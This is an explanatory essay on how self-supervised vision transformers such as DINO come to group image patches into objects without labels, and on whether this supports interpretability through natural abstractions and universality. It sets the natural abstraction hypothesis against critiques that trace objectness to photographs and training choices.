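# What emergent objectness would imply for interpreting vision models

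## How vision models find objects without labels, and what is inferred from it

Some vision models learn from images alone, through tasks that a program creates from those images, with no human labels. Researchers call this self-supervised training. Several of these models learn to group the parts of a picture that belong to one object, even though nobody trained them to do it. This grouping is called emergent objectness. It bears on how far interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network represents by reading its internal activity, can go for vision models.

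The finding is appealing because people also divide scenes into objects. If models and people arrive at the same units independently, researchers may be able to interpret a model in human terms. Whether that follows depends on how the models work and what the experiments measured.

### From pixels to patches

Most of the models at issue are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, the design behind modern language models, directly to sequences of image patches. The model cuts an image into small square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image 224 pixels square gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a list of fixed length (384 numbers in a common small version). The model then adds a code for the patch's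 position. The list that represents a patch at a given layer is called its patch embedding. One extra list, the class token, does not correspond to any place in the image and gathers a summary of the whole.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller models. Patches exchange information only through an operation called attention. The layer computes three more lists of numbers for every patch: a query, a key and a value. To update patch A, the layer compares A's query with the key of every patch by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the output for A is the weighted average of all the values. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all patches and d is the length of each list. Each layer runs several of these computations,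 called heads, in parallel.

After a few layers, the embedding of a patch on a dog's ear therefore contains information from the rest of the dog and from the lawn. If the model groups patches by object, that grouping has to appear in the relations between these embeddings or in the attention weights.

### DINO and the 2021 attention maps

The best-known case is DINO, a training method from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). It trains two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. A program cuts two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the image, and several small ones from each image, then distorts their colours and sharpness. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of slots that have no assigned meaning. Training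 adjusts the student so that its distribution for one crop matches the teacher's for a different crop of the same image, by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ P_teacher log P_student, summed over the slots.

The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's and are not trained directly. At each step, each teacher weight becomes a mix of at least 99.6% its old value and the rest the student's value. Subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpening its distribution keep the two networks from producing the same output for every image.

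In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a small crop may contain only an ear, while a large crop contains the dog and some grass. The student has to produce from the ear what the teacher produces from the larger crop. This plausibly favours information about the dog over information about particular blades of grass, and *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) explains DINO's object-level features in much this way. The explanation is an intuition rather than a derivation. The training signal applies only to the class token, so nothing in it specifies the dog's outline.

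Caron and colleagues plotted how much attention the class token gives to each patch in the last layer of DINO, a model trained without labels. The maps traced the shapes of objects, with different heads picking out different objects or parts. To measure this, they kept the patches that held 60% of the attention, treated them as a mask, and compared the mask with hand-drawn ones for the everyday photographs of the PASCAL VOC12 dataset. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. With 16-pixel patches, DINO scored 45.9, the same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3, and a network with random weights scored 22.0.

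The supervised model hardly beat an untrained one. But the comparison only covers where a single token's attention falls in the best head of each model. A supervised network could do badly here and still have plenty of information about object boundaries in its patch embeddings.

### From similar patches to a mask

Attention maps are noisy, and the methods that followed mostly did not use the class token. These methods perform label-free object discovery, which means finding the objects in an image from the internal signals of a model trained without labels. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOST, which compares the keys of the patches in DINO's last layer. LOST assumes that patches within an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that an object covers less of the image than the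 background does. A patch that resembles few others is therefore probably on an object.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose an image has six patches in two rows of three, with a bird in the middle column, and each patch's key has only two numbers instead of several hundred.

| Patch | Content | Key | Similar patches (itself included) | Score against the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top left | sky | (2, 0) | 4 | −6 |
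| B, top middle | bird | (−1, 2) | 3 | 9 |
| C, top right | pale cloud | (3, 2) | 5 | −3 |
| D, bottom left | sky | (2, −1) | 4 | −9 |
| E, bottom middle | bird | (−2, 1) | 2 | 9 |
| F, bottom right | sky | (1, 0) | 4 | −3 |

LOST counts two patches as similar when the dot product of their keys is zero or more. B and E are similar because their product is (−1)(−2) + (2)(1) = 4, while A and E are not, because theirs is −4. Patch E has the fewest similar patches, so it becomes the first seed. LOST then checks the patches with the lowest counts (the 100 lowest in practice, the two lowest here) and adds those similar to E as seeds, which here adds B. Finally, it sums the dot products of each patch's key with the keys of all the seeds. Patches with a total of zero or more form the mask.

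The cloud's product with B is 1, perhaps because both are pale, so LOST counts the two as similar. But its product with E is −4, which makes the total −3, so LOST excludes the cloud from the mask. The mask is B and E, the bird. On a real image, LOST would then keep the connected region around the seed and draw a box around it.

*Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes TokenCut, which uses the same keys but divides all the patches at once. It treats the patches as points in a network and measures the similarity of two patches by the cosine between their keys. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2 get a link of strength 1, and all other pairs get a link of strength 0.00001. In the example, the cosine between the cloud and B is about 0.12, so their link has a strength of only 0.00001. The strong links form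 a tight cluster of four background patches and a tight pair of bird patches.

The method then looks for the division into two groups with the smallest normalised cut. To calculate this, it divides the total strength of the links between the groups by the total strength of all the links each group has, then adds the two results. Separating the bird from the background gives a value of about 0.00002. Separating E alone would cut its strong link with B and give about 0.56. Trying every possible division would take far too long on a real image, so TokenCut solves an approximate version, (D − W)y = λDy, where W holds the link strengths and D the total for each patch. The solution with the second-smallest λ gives each patch a number, which here is 1 for every background patch and about −4 for both bird patches. TokenCut splits the patches at the average and takes the group with the largest absolute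 value as foreground. Small groups get large values, so this step also relies on the assumption that objects are smaller than backgrounds.

These methods are usually scored by CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the area shared by the predicted box and some object's true box is more than half their combined area. On PASCAL VOC07, boxes from DINO's attention maps score 45.8, LOST 61.9 and TokenCut 68.8. On a sample of about 20,000 images from COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, TokenCut scores 58.8. The architecture matters as well as the training. Siméoni and colleagues also ran LOST on a convolutional network, an older design without attention between patches, and it scored 36.8 on VOC07 with DINO training and 33.5 when trained with labels. LOST suits transformer keys, so some of the gap between the transformer and the convolutional network may come from the method.

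A model can also score low on these tests even when it contains object information. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 score far below the original DINO, although they are stronger models for most purposes. When the team fed the models white noise, a few directions in the keys still formed smooth patterns across the image. On natural photographs, 2% of the directions in a mid-sized DINOv3 hold 65% of the variation between patches, and they obscure the similarities that TokenCut relies on. Shrinking those directions, with no retraining, raised that model's score on VOC07 from 42.5 to 68.1. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, found useful signals in the queries and values as well as the keys, and in heads several layers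 below the last, while some heads in the last layer only added noise.

### Four things called an object

"Object" means at least four things in this research, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. An example is an image of two sheep standing flank to flank on grass, with a traffic sign behind them.

In the loosest sense, the object is the whole foreground. One region covers both sheep, and perhaps the sign, and everything else is background. In a stricter sense, an object is a single instance, so each sheep and the sign need separate regions. In a third sense, an object is the region covered by one category. All the sheep pixels then form one region, however many sheep there are, and grass and sky count as regions just as sheep do.

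The fourth comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose work suggests that infants divide the world into bounded things that move as wholes. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) defines a Spelke object as physical stuff that moves together in everyday interactions. This includes cups, dogs and cars, as well as things that have no name. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark on this idea by taking ordinary segmentation data and removing whatever would not move if pushed, such as sky, ground, kitchen sinks and traffic signs. In the paper's example, only two sheep remain. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) tests on the same benchmark and contrasts it with COCO, whose labels emphasize categories and instances instead of movement.

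Most of the evidence above concerns separating foreground from background, and Rawlekar and colleagues state that their method does only that. CorLoc does use the boxes of single instances, but it requires only one good box per image, and many VOC images contain only one large object. Scores are lower on tests that require finding every instance. *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs*, a 2023 survey by Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, lists a score of 5.8 out of 100 for TokenCut at detecting all the objects in COCO images, partly because TokenCut is designed to return only one region. The best method in the survey's table, which trains a detector on masks of this kind, reaches 21.9. The survey reports that these methods typically fail by merging similar objects that stand close together, because the objects have similar embeddings, so they would probably return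 the two sheep as one object.

Venkatesh and colleagues report that a model trained on video to predict motion finds Spelke objects better than DINO does. This is unsurprising, since DINO learned from still photographs, but it makes "DINO finds objects" a weaker claim than it sounds. Li and colleagues offer evidence that the embeddings also carry information about which patches belong to the same object instance. Whether that amounts to representing whole objects is a separate dispute.

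### Features, superposition, sparse autoencoders and probes

Interpreting a model requires more than finding regions, so researchers work with features. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activity that responds to some property of the input, such as fur, a curved edge or the colour red. Under a common working assumption, the linear feature hypothesis, an embedding is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. Li and colleagues adopt a version of this hypothesis when they split each patch embedding into one part for the patch's own attributes and another for the patches it belongs with.

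Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. Two numbers have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. As long as only one feature is active at a time, it remains clear which one it is. Hundreds of numbers have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so features stored this way interfere with each other much less. But because each number in the embedding then takes part in many unrelated features, a researcher learns little from reading the numbers one by one.

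A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given an embedding x, it computes a long list of activations a, most of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding as x̂ = Da, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. A typical training objective is ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣaᵢ, which penalises both reconstruction error and activity, so that each embedding is rebuilt from few features. Researchers then collect the image regions where a feature is most active and try to identify what they have in common. The rebuilt embedding never matches the original exactly. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so two people studying the same model can end up with different lists of features.

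A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activity to predict something already known about the input, such as whether a patch shows an animal. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding and converts it into a probability. For a question about two patches, a probe can multiply the entries of one embedding with those of the other. Li and colleagues used this method to decode whether two patches lie on the same object. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Probes can also find only properties that someone has labeled.

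### The inference in five steps

From emergent objectness to a readable model is a long way, and the argument that covers the distance has five steps.

1. Models trained without labels represent objects.
2. They do so because the structure of the world pushes any capable learner towards objects.
3. Different models therefore hold matching features.
4. People see objects too, so people can name those features.
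5. Reading the named features therefore tells researchers most of what a model represents.

The chain of claims comes from several authors, and no single source contains all of it. Many people who accept the first claim would not accept the last.

Step 1 has the most direct evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on what "object" means. The evidence is good if an object is foreground as distinct from background, but much less settled if it is a separate instance or a thing that moves as a unit.

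Step 2 proposes an explanation for why models find objects without labels. Its defenders argue that very different learners should all arrive at certain summaries of the world because those summaries are so useful and can be recovered from many different parts of a scene. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to make that argument precise. The rival explanation is that objectness comes from the photographs, the architecture or the training task. The weak result for the convolutional network under DINO training fits the rival explanation better, but it is one result with one method.

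Step 3 can fail even if step 2 holds, because two models can agree on an object's mask without having corresponding internal parts. For example, both might separate a dog from a lawn, but one might use a single direction to do this while the other spreads the information over forty directions.

Step 4 assumes that people have words for whatever features models share. Every vision model could have a feature that fires on the blurred strip where any near surface meets any far one, and ten people might still describe it in ten different ways. People may also be able to name a feature that only one model has, so if step 3 fails, naming could still work, but people would have to start again with each new model.

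Step 5 should specify what "most" measures. It could mean most of the features in the dictionary, most of the model's activity, or most of the influence on the model's output. Someone could correctly name every object feature in a model and still have covered only a small part of the model by all three measures.

The uncertainty in these steps also compounds. A reader who thinks each step has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance.

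## The case that objects are abstractions any capable model will find

The most developed argument for step 2, that the structure of the world pushes capable learners towards objects, is AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. He meant it to cover all learners, including people and animals as well as vision models. Someone who holds this view would find DINO's attention maps unsurprising, because they see a dog as a convergent abstraction, a summary of the world that many different learners arrive at independently. They would be more surprised by a capable vision model that had no representation of dogs.

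### The three claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information about the system that matters far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

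A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's rotation angle. Noise wipes out the other details before they can affect anything far away. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth made the same point with a water bottle. The bottle contains something like 6 × 10²³ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

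The hypothesis seems to favour objects in particular because their parts move together. A learner that knows a bottle's shape, orientation and cap position also knows roughly where its base is. Spelke objects, which move as wholes, compress well in this way, but an arbitrary grouping such as half a dog and a patch of lawn does not.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, uses the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat to explain why different learners might settle on the same summaries. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because those movements never affect it in a way it could predict. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so does almost any other creature with an interest in the cat, whatever that interest is.

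The early evidence for these claims is uneven. One check on abstractability used a simulated network of randomly connected variables. According to a summary posted under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, about 3 to 10 dimensions captured what two distant regions of 110 variables each had in common. This matches Wentworth's prediction, but only in an artificial world. The simulation also cannot test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

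To support human-compatibility and convergence, Wentworth points to how children learn words. A child who learned "apple" by considering every possible way of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and non-apples would need something like 2 to the power of a million examples, but children need only one or two. They must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts that largely matches the list of the adults who teach them. This is a good argument about people, but people share a basic brain structure and an evolutionary history, and Chan, Lang and Jenner regard similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

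People's concepts also differ. One commenter on Wentworth's post cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by tracking how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding what the navigators meant. Wentworth replied that learners can pick different concepts from one common stock. A tribe on a tropical island has no concept of snow, but snow is still in the stock. He also claimed that the stock is roughly discrete, meaning that no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to snow.

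Whether abstractions are discrete matters a great deal to an interpreter. A learner could in principle track a gear's speed ω and its temperature T separately, or track a blend aω + bT for any numbers a and b. If models learned arbitrary blends like this, their features would resemble human concepts without matching them, and every label would be slightly wrong. Another commenter proposed the weaker hypothesis that human abstractions are among many useful ones. In that case, an interpreter would still have to find the human ones.

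### The universality claim

Interpretability researchers arrived at a similar idea by looking inside networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. They called this claim universality and described it as speculative.

Their evidence concerned two families of features in the early layers of vision networks. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail borders a smooth area, as it often does along the outline of an object in front of a blurred background. The team found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all convolutional but quite different in design. They also saw low-level features recur in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection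 of labelled pictures.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and both features are much simpler than an object. The essay does describe a detector for dogs' heads that works whichever way the head is facing, but only in InceptionV1. They also warned that correlation can mislead, because units in two models might fire on the same pictures while one detects fur and the other a dog's body.

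The high-low frequency detectors show that several models can converge on a feature that doesn't match a concept people already had. The team had not expected such a feature and was confused by it at first, although it seemed simple once they understood it.

### Two conditions on a summary

The argument so far explains why learners need summaries, but not whether they need the same ones, since two learners could make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's.

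Their theory concerns latent variables, which a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In a photograph of a car from the side, X₁ could be the patches on the front half of the car, X₂ the patches on the rear half, and the candidate latent Λ the colour of the paint. The theory places two conditions on Λ.

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

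Mediation means that the two halves are independent once Λ is known, so looking at the front reveals nothing more about the rear. Redundancy means that either half is enough to work out Λ. In practice both conditions hold only approximately. Approximate redundancy means that H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each half, where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing that half. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container, and given that reading, the molecules in one part carry almost no information about those in a distant part.

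Mediation requires Λ to include everything the two halves share, while redundancy requires it to exclude anything that only one half reveals. Some rough judgements about an ordinary photograph of a car show the tension between these conditions.

| Candidate for Λ | Does each half reveal it? | Are the halves independent given it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paint colour | Nearly always | No, they still share the model of car and the light |
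| Colour, model, light and position together | Mostly | Nearly |
| The driver's face | No, only the front half | No |
| Every pixel of the front half | No, only the front half | Yes, trivially |

Paint colour alone is redundant but is not a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell use a bike's colour only to illustrate redundancy, and they note that some sets of variables have no natural latent.

### Why one learner's concept translates into another's

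As a simpler illustration of the theorem, suppose every car is the same model, parked in the same spot under the same light. Only the paint colour and some random grain in each patch vary. Colour is then a natural latent, and a learner called Alice uses it. A second learner, Bob, may use any latent that makes the two halves independent, as long as his predictions about them match Alice's.

Suppose Bob tries to get by with "warm" and "cool", and half of the warm cars are red and half orange. Given "warm", Bob has to treat the halves as independent. He must then expect a quarter of warm cars to be red in front and orange behind, and another quarter to be the reverse. Alice expects no two-coloured cars, so Bob's predictions do not match hers and "warm" is not an acceptable latent. The general argument follows the same lines:

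1. Each half determines the colour, so the colour read from the front always matches the colour read from the rear.
2. For any given value of Bob's latent, the two halves are independent, and so are the two readings.
3. Independent readings can match every time only if there is just one value they can take.
4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes the colour, which makes colour a function of Bob's latent.

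Bob might, for example, track the batch of paint. If batches 17 and 22 are red and batch 31 is blue, a short lookup table converts his concept into Alice's. The table does not work in reverse, because "red" does not reveal the batch. If Bob's latent could also be read from either half, each concept could be converted into the other, and the two would be equivalent.

The result also holds approximately when the conditions are met with some error. Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept, where ε_med is the dependence between the halves that remains given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's concept that remains after seeing one half. With errors of 0.1 and 0.05 bits, that is 0.2 bits. If Alice's concept is one of eight equally common colours, it carries 3 bits, so Bob's latent would determine nearly all of it. The known bounds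 get worse as the number of parts grows, which is a reason to divide an image into two halves rather than 196 patches.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents satisfying mediation, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the front half as his latent, since it trivially accounts for everything it shares with the rear, or he could use the rear half for the same reason. Alice's concept can be a function of each choice only if it can be determined from each half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

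None of this proves that Bob will form the concept of colour, but the paper gives two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so it suits a learner with limited capacity to carry information from what it sees to what it predicts. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, so it suits a learner whose inputs are sometimes missing or unreliable, as when a van hides half the car. Vision models seem to face both pressures, but how strong they are in any particular network has to be measured.

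### What an interpreter would gain

If the hypothesis is true, researchers have reason to expect features for cars, wheels and dogs in an unfamiliar vision model before looking inside it. If they don't find them, a poor search method is a more likely explanation than a strange model. Wentworth said on AXRP that researchers should be able to look inside neural networks and find natural abstractions, given the right mathematics. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that they would also need to be good enough at looking.

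The second benefit is that labels would carry over from one model to another. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would fill in once and then consult for every model. If universality is mostly false, they wrote, interpreters would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope those models stop changing every year. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a feature that survives retraining is worth far more study than one that disappears with the next version.

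Wentworth's larger ambition in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* was to build a tool that would take in an environment and return its abstractions in a standard form, much as a thermometer returns a temperature. The final test of the hypothesis would be to use the tool on the real world and check whether people recognised the output. Such a tool would give interpretability researchers a list of expected concepts that did not come from the model under study. They could compare the model's features against that list, whereas now they mostly guess what a feature represents from examples of where it fires.

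### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem applies to learners that assign the same probabilities to the same observations. A person and a vision model do not do this, and DINO does not assign probabilities to images at all, so applying the theorem to DINO is an analogy.

Defenders can answer part of this. Alice and Bob have to agree only about the two parts in question, and the independence has to hold only within each learner's own model. But in discussion of the 2025 paper, its authors acknowledged that the theorem can fail when the two sets of predictions only roughly agree. They pointed to another version of the theory, based on the length of computer programs, that tolerates such differences.

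Objects also fit the conditions less well than colours do. A patch of black fur could belong to a dog or a cat, and the animal is a dog partly because of how the patches are arranged. Wentworth has accepted that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts. He would like a looser condition, under which most small random samples of the parts reveal the concept, but the obvious formulation fails.

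Using bigger parts helps, since either half of a dog is usually enough to show that it is a dog. But someone has to pick out the dog before dividing it in two. The theorem takes the parts as given, whereas emergent objectness is about how a model sorts patches into dog and lawn. A defender could instead define an object as a set of patches that has a rich natural latent. This definition is attractive and fits the water bottle well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will search for such sets.

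For interpretability, the most serious gap is that a translation can exist without being useful. Bob could store every pixel of the front half of the car and form no concept of colour. The theorem would still hold, because colour is a function of those pixels. But that function is a complete colour recogniser, which the interpreter has to supply, so the interpreter gains nothing by looking inside Bob's model. The theorem guarantees only that some function exists, however complicated, while sparse autoencoders and simple probes look for a direction in the model's activity.

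Wentworth conceded a version of this point on AXRP, saying that a system can behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with apparent noise in between. He replied that training also favours solutions that keep working after small changes to the weights or the data, and he expects readable structure to come from that. This is plausible, since changing a few weights would probably ruin an encryption scheme, but it is an expectation about training that the translation theorem does not address. After Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised gaps in the theory, Wentworth agreed that his results up to then had not covered how a mind encodes its abstractions. The 2025 paper also covers what information a latent contains, but not how a network stores it.

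In the discussion of the 2025 paper, the authors warned that anyone who tries to apply the theorem directly to large language models is probably deeply confused, about natural abstractions among other things. They see the theorem as groundwork for a general theory of agency. A vision transformer comes no closer than a language model to meeting the theorem's assumptions, so the warning seems to apply equally to using the theorem to explain DINO.

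Critics have also complained that the programme has produced few experiments. Wentworth replies that the theory has not yet settled some of the details an experimenter would need to know whether a test measures the right thing. That is a fair reason to be patient with a young theory, but the support for convergence then has to come from elsewhere. Wentworth and Lorell cite work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks are converging on a common representation, although training on the same human-made data could produce the same effect. Chan, Lang and Jenner call the wider evidence on networks mixed.

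The strongest support for this view in vision may be DINO's training task, which resembles the redundancy condition. The student is trained to match the teacher across crops, which favours features that many different crops reveal. For a photograph of a car, these plausibly include the presence of a car. Training favours colour less because the program distorts the colours of the crops. What DINO can recover from any part of an image therefore depends on both the world and what its designers chose to distort.

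## The case that objectness is a product of photographs and training

A second view is that emergent objectness comes mostly from human choices about what to photograph and how to train models. Vision models learn from pictures that people took, at human scale, of things people care about. DINO's designers also chose how to distort the image crops used in training. When several models divide pictures into the same objects, their agreement may come from the data and methods they share. It would then be weak evidence about what a learner with different data would find.

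People who hold this view can accept that current models agree. They dispute step 2 of the inference, which attributes this agreement to the structure of the world, so they doubt that it will extend to models trained in other ways.

### Pictures that people took

In biology, an Umwelt is the part of the world that a creature can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that a neural network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and training task, and that current vision models share a human-centred one. These models learn from photographs of human surroundings, and their designers adapt even label-free training to tasks that people find useful.

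DINO's objectness could come from photographers' tendency to put their subject near the middle of the frame. A square crop that covers half the area of a square picture has sides about 71% as long as the picture's, so it always includes the middle 41% of the picture in each direction. A dog in the middle will therefore appear in both of DINO's large crops, while a flower bed at the left edge may appear in only one. As a result, matching the teacher across crops favours information about the dog. On a photograph of a pebble beach with no subject, the same task would favour the texture of the pebbles. This mechanism is a conjecture, but it would produce objectness from the framing of photographs even if objects had no special status for learners in general.

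Newer models learn from far more pictures, but developers still choose many of them because they resemble collections that people assembled. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a training set of 142 million images, built by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones close to those in ImageNet, Google Landmarks and other curated sets. *DINOv3* (2025) reports starting with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selecting from them in several ways, including by similarity to chosen datasets. It also reports that batches of only ImageNet images made up 10% of training.

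An earlier model can also influence which images a later one is trained on. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) introduces LingBot-Vision, whose developers reduced 2 billion web images to 161 million. They retrieved about five sixths of these by similarity to curated images, using DINOv2 to measure the similarity. If LingBot-Vision and DINOv2 turn out to share features, the two models will not be fully independent evidence. LingBot-Vision matches or beats DINOv2 and DINOv3 on tasks that need detail across the whole image, despite simpler data selection, and its developers credit the training task. That fits the second view's claim that training matters as well as photographs.

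### Which features researchers notice

The evidence for convergence may also look stronger than it is because researchers notice and report the features they recognise. A detector for curves or dogs' heads is easy to spot in a second model. Olah and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and few people would think to look for its counterpart in other models.

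The effect could be large. Suppose two models have 1,000 features each, and people recognise 100 in each model. Of those 100, 80 have a match in the other model, but only 90 of the remaining 900 do. A researcher who compares only the recognisable features will report 80% agreement, while the figure for all the features is 17%.

The choice of test can have a similar effect. Scores on PASCAL VOC and COCO depend on matching labelled objects, so grouping patches in some other consistent way doesn't raise a model's score. Bosch and colleagues warn that common methods of comparing networks with brains are flexible enough to hide real differences, and that averaging scores over many images can hide them too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, raises the possibility that some of the reported agreement between models reflects chance correlations.

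Selecting recognisable features for comparison weakens the evidence that models converge, but it doesn't show that they diverge. The unrecognised features might match just as well, and finding out would require comparing them. High-low frequency detectors are a small piece of evidence that unexpected features can match, since they surprised Olah and colleagues but recurred across models.

### Whether more varied data would help

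Defenders of convergence can reply that their claim is about what happens as training data grow more diverse. If developers add satellite images, medical scans and microscope slides to the photographs, fewer ways of representing images will work for all of them, so capable models should become more alike. Disagreement between models trained on narrow data would then be a result of that narrowness, not evidence against convergence.

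Critics answer that a larger collection still shows the world as people measured it, so combining sources broadens the human perspective but doesn't remove it. Engineers chose the resolution of the satellite's camera, and somebody decided which regions were worth imaging. Medical scans follow the categories of human medicine. Ordinary cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes detect.

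Photographers choose what appears in the data, but they do not make a dog's head and tail move together. If that regularity appears however anyone measures the dog, human selection is a poor reason to doubt it. Bosch and colleagues concede something close to this when they note that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all reveal solid objects that block the way, and accept that some features may be universal. They object to the claim that all capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. Their concession covers only solid obstacles, which resemble Spelke objects more than categories such as "dog".

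*The Concept of Representation in ML* offers a more modest reading, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. This reading leaves open what reality is like, and an interpreter who studies only models trained on photographs may not need to know. The dispute matters in practice when someone wants to apply labels from these models to one trained on other kinds of data.

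### Why pictures alone do not settle the factors

A mathematical result also casts doubt on whether data alone could force learners to agree. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee, from observations alone, a representation in which each number tracks one real factor behind the pictures, such as an object's size. Such a guarantee also requires assumptions about the model and the data.

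Suppose a program draws a ball using two numbers, its position p and its size s. Both numbers measure distance from the average, follow the same standard bell curve and are independent of each other. Two new numbers can be made by blending them:

a = (p + s)/√2

b = (p − s)/√2

A ball with p = 1 and s = 1 has a ≈ 1.41 and b = 0. Since a and b determine p and s, a second program could draw the same ball from a and b. Like p and s, a and b are independent and follow standard bell curves, because a round, two-dimensional bell curve looks the same when rotated. The two programs therefore draw the same pictures equally often, and no one could tell which program was used, however many pictures they had. A model that tracks p and s has separated the first program's factors but mixed up the second's.

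The full proof covers independent factors with other continuous distributions. It reshapes each factor into a bell curve, rotates the result and then undoes the reshaping. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so there are infinitely many alternatives that mix the factors.

Someone interpreting the model faces the same problem here as with a model that tracks blends of a gear's speed and temperature. The theory of natural latents does not solve this problem. If each half of a picture is enough to determine the ball's position and size, the pair (p, s) can be a natural latent, but so can (a, b), because it carries the same information.

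Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably identify the good models without labels. These were small models that compress and rebuild images, so the result may not apply to large vision transformers.

The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, but a particular model may still find the right factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for the structure that real images may have, and that a training method may happen to favour the right solution. Wentworth's supporters can attribute the missing structure to the world, while critics can attribute it to photographs, architectures and training tasks. Neither side can rely on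 the number of pictures alone.

### When pictures do settle the objects

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives assumptions strong enough to prove that a model can learn to represent objects separately. In its setup, each object has its own group of numbers, called a slot, and a renderer turns the slots into a picture. The renderer has to meet two conditions.

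Compositionality: Iⱼ and Iₖ share no pixels when j ≠ k

Irreducibility: rank(J of S and T together) < rank(J of S) + rank(J of T)

Here Iₖ is the set of pixels that respond to small changes in slot k, so the first condition means each pixel depends on at most one object. In the second condition, S and T are any two groups that together make up one object's pixels. J describes how a group of pixels responds to small changes in the slot's numbers, and its rank is the number of independent ways those pixels can change. The second condition means no object splits into independent parts.

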